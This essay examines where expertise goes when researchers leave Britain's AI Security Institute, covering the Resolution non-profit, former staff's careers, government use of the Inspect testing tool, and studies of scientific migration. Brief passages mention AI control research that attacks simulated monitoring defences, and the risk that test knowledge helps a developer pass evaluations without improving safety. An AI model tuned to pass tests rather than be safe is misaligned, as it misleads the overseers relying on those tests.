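In May 2026 Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, announced that he would return to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a non-profit called Resolution. It studies how to ensure that AI systems far more capable than people behave as intended. Three of its seven founders came from AISI: Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau. Resolution expected more researchers from the institute's Alignment Team to join.

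AISI therefore lost part of a working group, which is probably more damaging than losing the same number of people from different teams, judging by Waldinger's findings on dismissed German scientists and their co-authors. The Alignment Team also ran AISI's grant programme, the Alignment Project, so those who left may have included some of the people who knew the funded research best.

Resolution has a grant of up to $160 million to recruit with. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million from the philanthropic funder, plus $52 million that depends on hiring success and computing needs. The full sum is about £120 million, nearly two years of AISI's funding. The funder confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution says its pay is well above the norm for non-profits and universities, though it can't match the shares that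 AI companies offer.

Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years, and the conditional part of its grant gives it a financial reason to hire quickly. Some of the most suitable people work at national institutes. Resolution admits that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers, and it doesn't plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring. By contrast, when Irving announced his departure in *Reflections on AISI*, he recommended the institute to people early in their careers, partly because senior researchers would mentor them. His move may therefore lead the field to produce more research but train fewer beginners.

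Britain keeps some of the benefit. Irving planned to continue advising AISI, and Resolution lets researchers work remotely from London, so some of those who changed employer may have stayed in the country. Resolution will also publish openly by default, after checking whether a result could help someone do harm, so AISI can read its former staff's published work for free.

This arrangement suits Irving's field unusually well. Much of his research is mathematical theory about supervising AI systems, and others can use that theory without seeing any company's secrets. If the head of a biological testing team left for California, far less of their later work would reach London through published papers.

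Specialists who move do not bring access to unreleased models with them either. According to Resolution, AI companies will probably be unwilling to share their best models with outside groups that lack strong security, and a company might be unable to share them if somebody else controls access.

### Other people who left

Irving had an international reputation and could raise money for an organisation of his own, which most people who leave an institute can't do. The careers of seven others from AISI are much more varied.

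| Person | Work at AISI | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Helped to found the institute | Visiting fellow at Oxford; vice-chair in the drafting of an EU code of practice |
| Friederike Grosse-Holz | AI and the life sciences | Lead of AI safety at the EU AI Office |
| Tomek Korbak | Control and safety cases | Researcher at OpenAI |
| Ollie Matthews | Control | Researcher at OpenAI |
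| Peter Wallich | Risk management and training | Research programme manager at the Constellation Institute |
| Tom Reed | Testing models before release | Policy work at GovAI, then podcast host at 80,000 Hours |
| Brigit Goebelbecker | Strategy | Chief executive of the Cooperative AI Foundation from October 2026 |

Korbak had already worked at Anthropic, so he has brought his skills to at least three employers. He also mentors in the San Francisco Bay Area for MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, according to MATS's *Tomek Korbak*. Matthews was on AISI's Control team and now works on alignment, according to his MATS profile.

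People who study AI control have a particular reason to join a company, because some companies now have real defences to work on. Irving recalled in *Reflections on AISI* that no developer had such defences when the institute began this research, so researchers had to simulate them and then attack the simulations. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitors that review what their AI agents do. Former AISI staff may have contributed to that change, but the companies also had their own researchers working on the problem.

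A company that hires a government tester could use that person's knowledge to make a safer model, or to make one that does better on the government's test without being any safer. An institute can guard against the second outcome with little effort by changing its private test questions whenever someone who knows them leaves for a developer.

Grosse-Holz's move brought British testing experience to a regulator, the EU AI Office. The office can fine companies, which AISI can't, so if she judges a model dangerous, the consequences could be greater in Brussels than in London. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* lists her, along with recruits from Oxford and Google, among the office's successes in attracting technical talent. CPDP's conference profile, *Friederike Grosse-Holz*, gives her current role.

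Rajkumar also contributed to European regulation without becoming an EU official. He left the civil service in August 2024, after two years, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). He then helped lead the drafting of the code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which helps companies comply with EU law. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar* adds that he had earlier researched AI in Montréal and written software for start-ups in San Francisco.

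Some useful expertise is not technical. Goebelbecker spent two years helping AISI's executives as the institute grew from dozens of staff to hundreds, according to CAIF, the foundation she now leads. A new institute in another country might need someone with her experience before it needs a second red team. Reed mentioned his work on pre-release testing when he introduced himself to 80,000 Hours listeners, and he can now help a wide audience understand it.

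These seven people are not a representative sample of the people who have left AISI. They have public profiles because their new employers had a reason to advertise their time at the institute. Someone who joined a bank, or stopped work to look after a parent, would be much harder to find. The profiles generally don't give nationality, so they rarely show who was a foreign specialist or who has gone home. Their careers show that expertise reaches companies, regulators and charities, but not how much goes to each.

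People can also spread expertise without resigning. Paul Christiano, a senior technical adviser at the American testing centre, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI. The foundation's announcement described him as a current adviser to the centre. OpenAI gains someone who has evaluated models for the government, including their abilities that matter to national security. But the centre tests OpenAI's models and those of its competitors, so Christiano faces much the same conflict of interest as someone on secondment from a company.

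### Where governments use Inspect

Inspect, AISI's testing software, can spread the institute's methods without anyone changing jobs. JJ Allaire, who created it, had worked on two popular open-source projects, RStudio and Quarto, according to OpenUK's *Case Study* (2024). AISI released Inspect to the public in May 2024. The program gives a model a series of tasks, scores the answers and records what happened, so that another team can repeat the test.

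The clearest evidence that foreign governments use Inspect comes from the United States. NIST, the standards agency, reported that the American centre tested DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model, with Inspect's built-in agent, which lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. The evaluation also included PortBench, a private American test of whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. An institute can evidently share the software that runs a test while keeping the questions private.

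Slides from Korea AISI also list Inspect as one of two tools for joint tests by the international network of AI institutes, alongside Singapore's Moonshot. The first round tested Meta's Llama 3.1, and the second tested models from Mistral and Google in ten languages. Common software was not enough to make the results comparable. The participants found that they also needed to agree on methods, that scoring was partly subjective and that translations were imperfect.

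In 2025 the network tested AI agents. Britain led the cybersecurity tests, and Singapore led those on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The other participants were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea. The EU AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The office may well have used Inspect, because AISI was in charge, but one exercise wouldn't show that it uses the software routinely.

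AISI says that other government institutions have adopted Inspect for their own evaluations, but it doesn't name them, so outsiders can trace few uses to a particular government. Private organisations have been more open. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, tried Inspect for three months and then abandoned its own software. METR, another testing organisation, has built its evaluation platform on Inspect.

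Some of the benefit comes back to Britain. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect's code, and AISI can use their improvements. Allaire has founded a company called Meridian Labs, and Inspect remains in wide use.

AISI has since released the Engineering Playbook, a longer guide to the systems around Inspect. It explains how to isolate untrusted code, record calls to companies' models and run large models on a supercomputer. AISI suggests that other organisations could use it to build "their own AISI". A government with good engineers and no experienced testers could save months this way, but it would still need someone to decide which dangers to test for and whether a worrying score matters.

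Wide use of Inspect can spread its errors. If it wrongly recorded some refusals as harmful answers, institutes in three countries might publish the same mistake and treat their matching results as confirmation. They could guard against this by occasionally repeating an important test with different software.

### What earlier migrations did to science

The careers of people who left AISI show where they went, but not whether their arrival changed anyone else's work. Economists have studied that question by examining sudden migrations in which politics, rather than the state of a scientific field, determined when people moved.

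Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, studied chemists who fled Nazi Germany for the United States. They found that patenting by US inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' research fields relative to the fields of other German chemists.

The émigrés might have worked in areas that were already growing in America, so Moser and her co-authors repeated the analysis using the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when they had no reason to plan for American careers. They still found a substantial increase, which came mainly from new inventors entering those fields. Inventors who were already there did not become more productive.

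Ganguli (2015), in *Immigration and Ideas*, tested whether Russian scientists who moved to the United States brought their earlier ideas with them. She found that American citations to Soviet-era papers increased in the cities and fields where Russian scientists settled. She also matched papers by scientists who later emigrated with similar papers by others. After an author moved to the United States, American scientists cited that author's old papers more often than the matched ones.

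The increase was largest for important papers and for papers that Americans could already have read. Publication alone had evidently not led them to use the ideas. Meeting the author, or hearing a colleague recommend the work, probably persuaded them to. This suggests that an AI specialist could make even public research more useful to a new employer.

*The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) found that Americans who faced more competition from Soviet mathematicians published less after the Soviets arrived. More than 300 Soviet mathematicians moved to the United States after 1992. The study compared Americans in subjects where Soviet mathematics was particularly strong, such as partial differential equations, with Americans whose work overlapped less. Those in the first group were also more likely to move to a lower-ranked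 university or stop publishing, and less likely to write an outstanding paper. The newcomers' own papers roughly made up for the loss, but total output did not grow much.

The three studies measured different things, so they disagree less than they first seem to. Patents in a field can rise because more people enter it, even if nobody already there patents more. Citations show that people use an idea, but an American mathematician could use a Soviet theorem and lose a job to its author in the same year.

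Chemistry also had more room for newcomers than mathematics. A chemical company could hire more chemists if it expected to sell what they invented, while mathematicians competed for university posts and journal space that grew slowly. This could plausibly explain the different results, but nobody has tested it by applying the same method to both groups.

AI security could resemble either case. AISI had no technical vacancies in November 2026, so a foreign recruit might have taken a place that a British researcher wanted. But Resolution's grant was then paying for dozens of new jobs elsewhere, and a recruit is more likely to bring others into the field when funding for jobs is growing.

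All three studies measured knowledge made public in patents or papers. They are reasonable evidence about specialists who publish or release software, but much weaker evidence about a tester whose best work goes into a confidential report, because new researchers can't enter a field whose results they never see.

### Where AI researchers move now

There seem to be no statistics on where AI security specialists move, and figures for AI researchers more broadly depend heavily on what counts as a move. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American universities or companies in 2019. In 2025, 87 of them were at American institutions. Carnegie compared only the country of each person's institution at the two dates, so someone who left for three years and came back would appear never to have moved.

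Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to America had fallen by 89% since 2017, including a fall of 80% in the latest year. This is compatible with the Carnegie result, because a country can keep nearly everyone who has already settled and still receive few new arrivals. A fall of 80% in one year is very steep, but career databases often record moves late, so later editions might show a smaller drop.

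*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traces the careers of about 200 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers. More than half had only ever studied or worked at Chinese institutions, and about a quarter had been at an American institution at some point. DeepSeek gained from returning researchers, but it relied mainly on people who had trained in China.

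Studies like these usually infer a move from the institution named on a paper or a profile, which is unreliable when people work remotely. If a former AISI researcher stays in London and works for Resolution, her new affiliation would make it look as if she had moved to Berkeley. An institute could get better data by asking all departing staff for their next employer and the country they will live in.

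### The brain drain dispute

Critics of international recruitment complain that a poorer country pays to educate a specialist and a richer one gets the work. In a field this small, a few departures can matter a lot. Suppose a country has ten people who can test an AI model, and three take jobs in London. The remaining seven would each have to do 43% more to get the same amount of testing done. If the three who left included the only tester who could judge a model's answers in Swahili, extra effort by the others wouldn't make up for that loss.

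The country also loses teachers, so its universities may train fewer students in AI security, and the best of those students will have fewer reasons to stay. The institute in London gains three more testers, but it will probably test for the dangers that most concern Britain.

Emigrants may remain useful to people in their home country. Agrawal, Kapur, McHale and Oettl (2011) tested this for India in *Brain Drain or Brain Bank?*, using citations in Indian patents to measure whose knowledge inventors drew on. They compared the benefit of having another inventor nearby with that of having one in the Indian diaspora, whose members they identified by surname.

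On average, emigration harmed access to knowledge for inventors in India, because a colleague nearby was more useful than one abroad. But contacts abroad were especially valuable for India's most important inventions. Emigration could therefore weaken a country's routine work while improving its best work.

This reply is weaker in AI security than in most fields. A Kenyan engineer in London might learn of a serious flaw in a model that her former colleagues use every day, and a warning could help them more than years of her ordinary work. If the flaw is confidential, she can't tell them. Her employer could tell the Kenyan government officially, but then the benefit depends on relations between the two institutes rather than on her friendships.

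The other main reply is that some specialists return home. *Bridging the Gap* (Fry, 2023) studied African HIV researchers who trained in the United States and then went home. After one of them arrived at an African institution, colleagues who had never emigrated published more, mainly on HIV. The returnee's American contacts seem to have been an important reason. This result is better than the Indian one partly because the scientists came back and partly because HIV research is mostly open.

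A specialist who returns home still needs suitable work. Kahn and MacGarvie (2016), in *How Important Is U.S. Location for Research in Science?*, found that scientists whose visas required them to leave the United States did worse if they came from poor countries, but not if they came from rich ones. The gap could be wider for model testers, who need expensive computing power and the cooperation of foreign companies. A tester whose home institute has neither may end up teaching or writing ordinary software.

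Emigration can also encourage training. When the United States made more visas available to foreign nurses, nursing enrolment in the Philippines rose so much that the country gained about nine newly licensed nurses for each one who left (Abarcar and Theoharides, 2024, *Medical Worker Migration and Origin-Country Human Capital*). But the Philippines had many nursing colleges that could expand. A country with ten AI testers may have nobody to spare for teaching, and an institute that hires a handful of foreigners a year gives students little reason to train in the field.

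How much expertise a country loses when specialists emigrate is disputed, and the answer depends largely on what they would have done at home. If three testers leave for London and two of them would otherwise have built shopping websites because nobody at home was hiring testers, their country has lost one tester, but it has lost three if its government had funded jobs for all of them. The loss also depends on how many return within five or ten years and whether they then find work in the field.

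An institute that recruits internationally could help collect this evidence by following the foreign applicants it narrowly accepted and those it narrowly rejected, who should be similar in ability. After five years, it would compare what the two groups were doing, how often they worked with people in their home countries, and whether their former colleagues had improved. Some of the rejected applicants would have emigrated anyway, to another institute or a company, so refusing to hire someone doesn't necessarily keep that person at home.

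Paying people to work from their own countries avoids part of the problem, but the Alignment Project's worldwide call led to grants in only a few countries. A fund meant to build skills in poorer countries would also have to pay for training.
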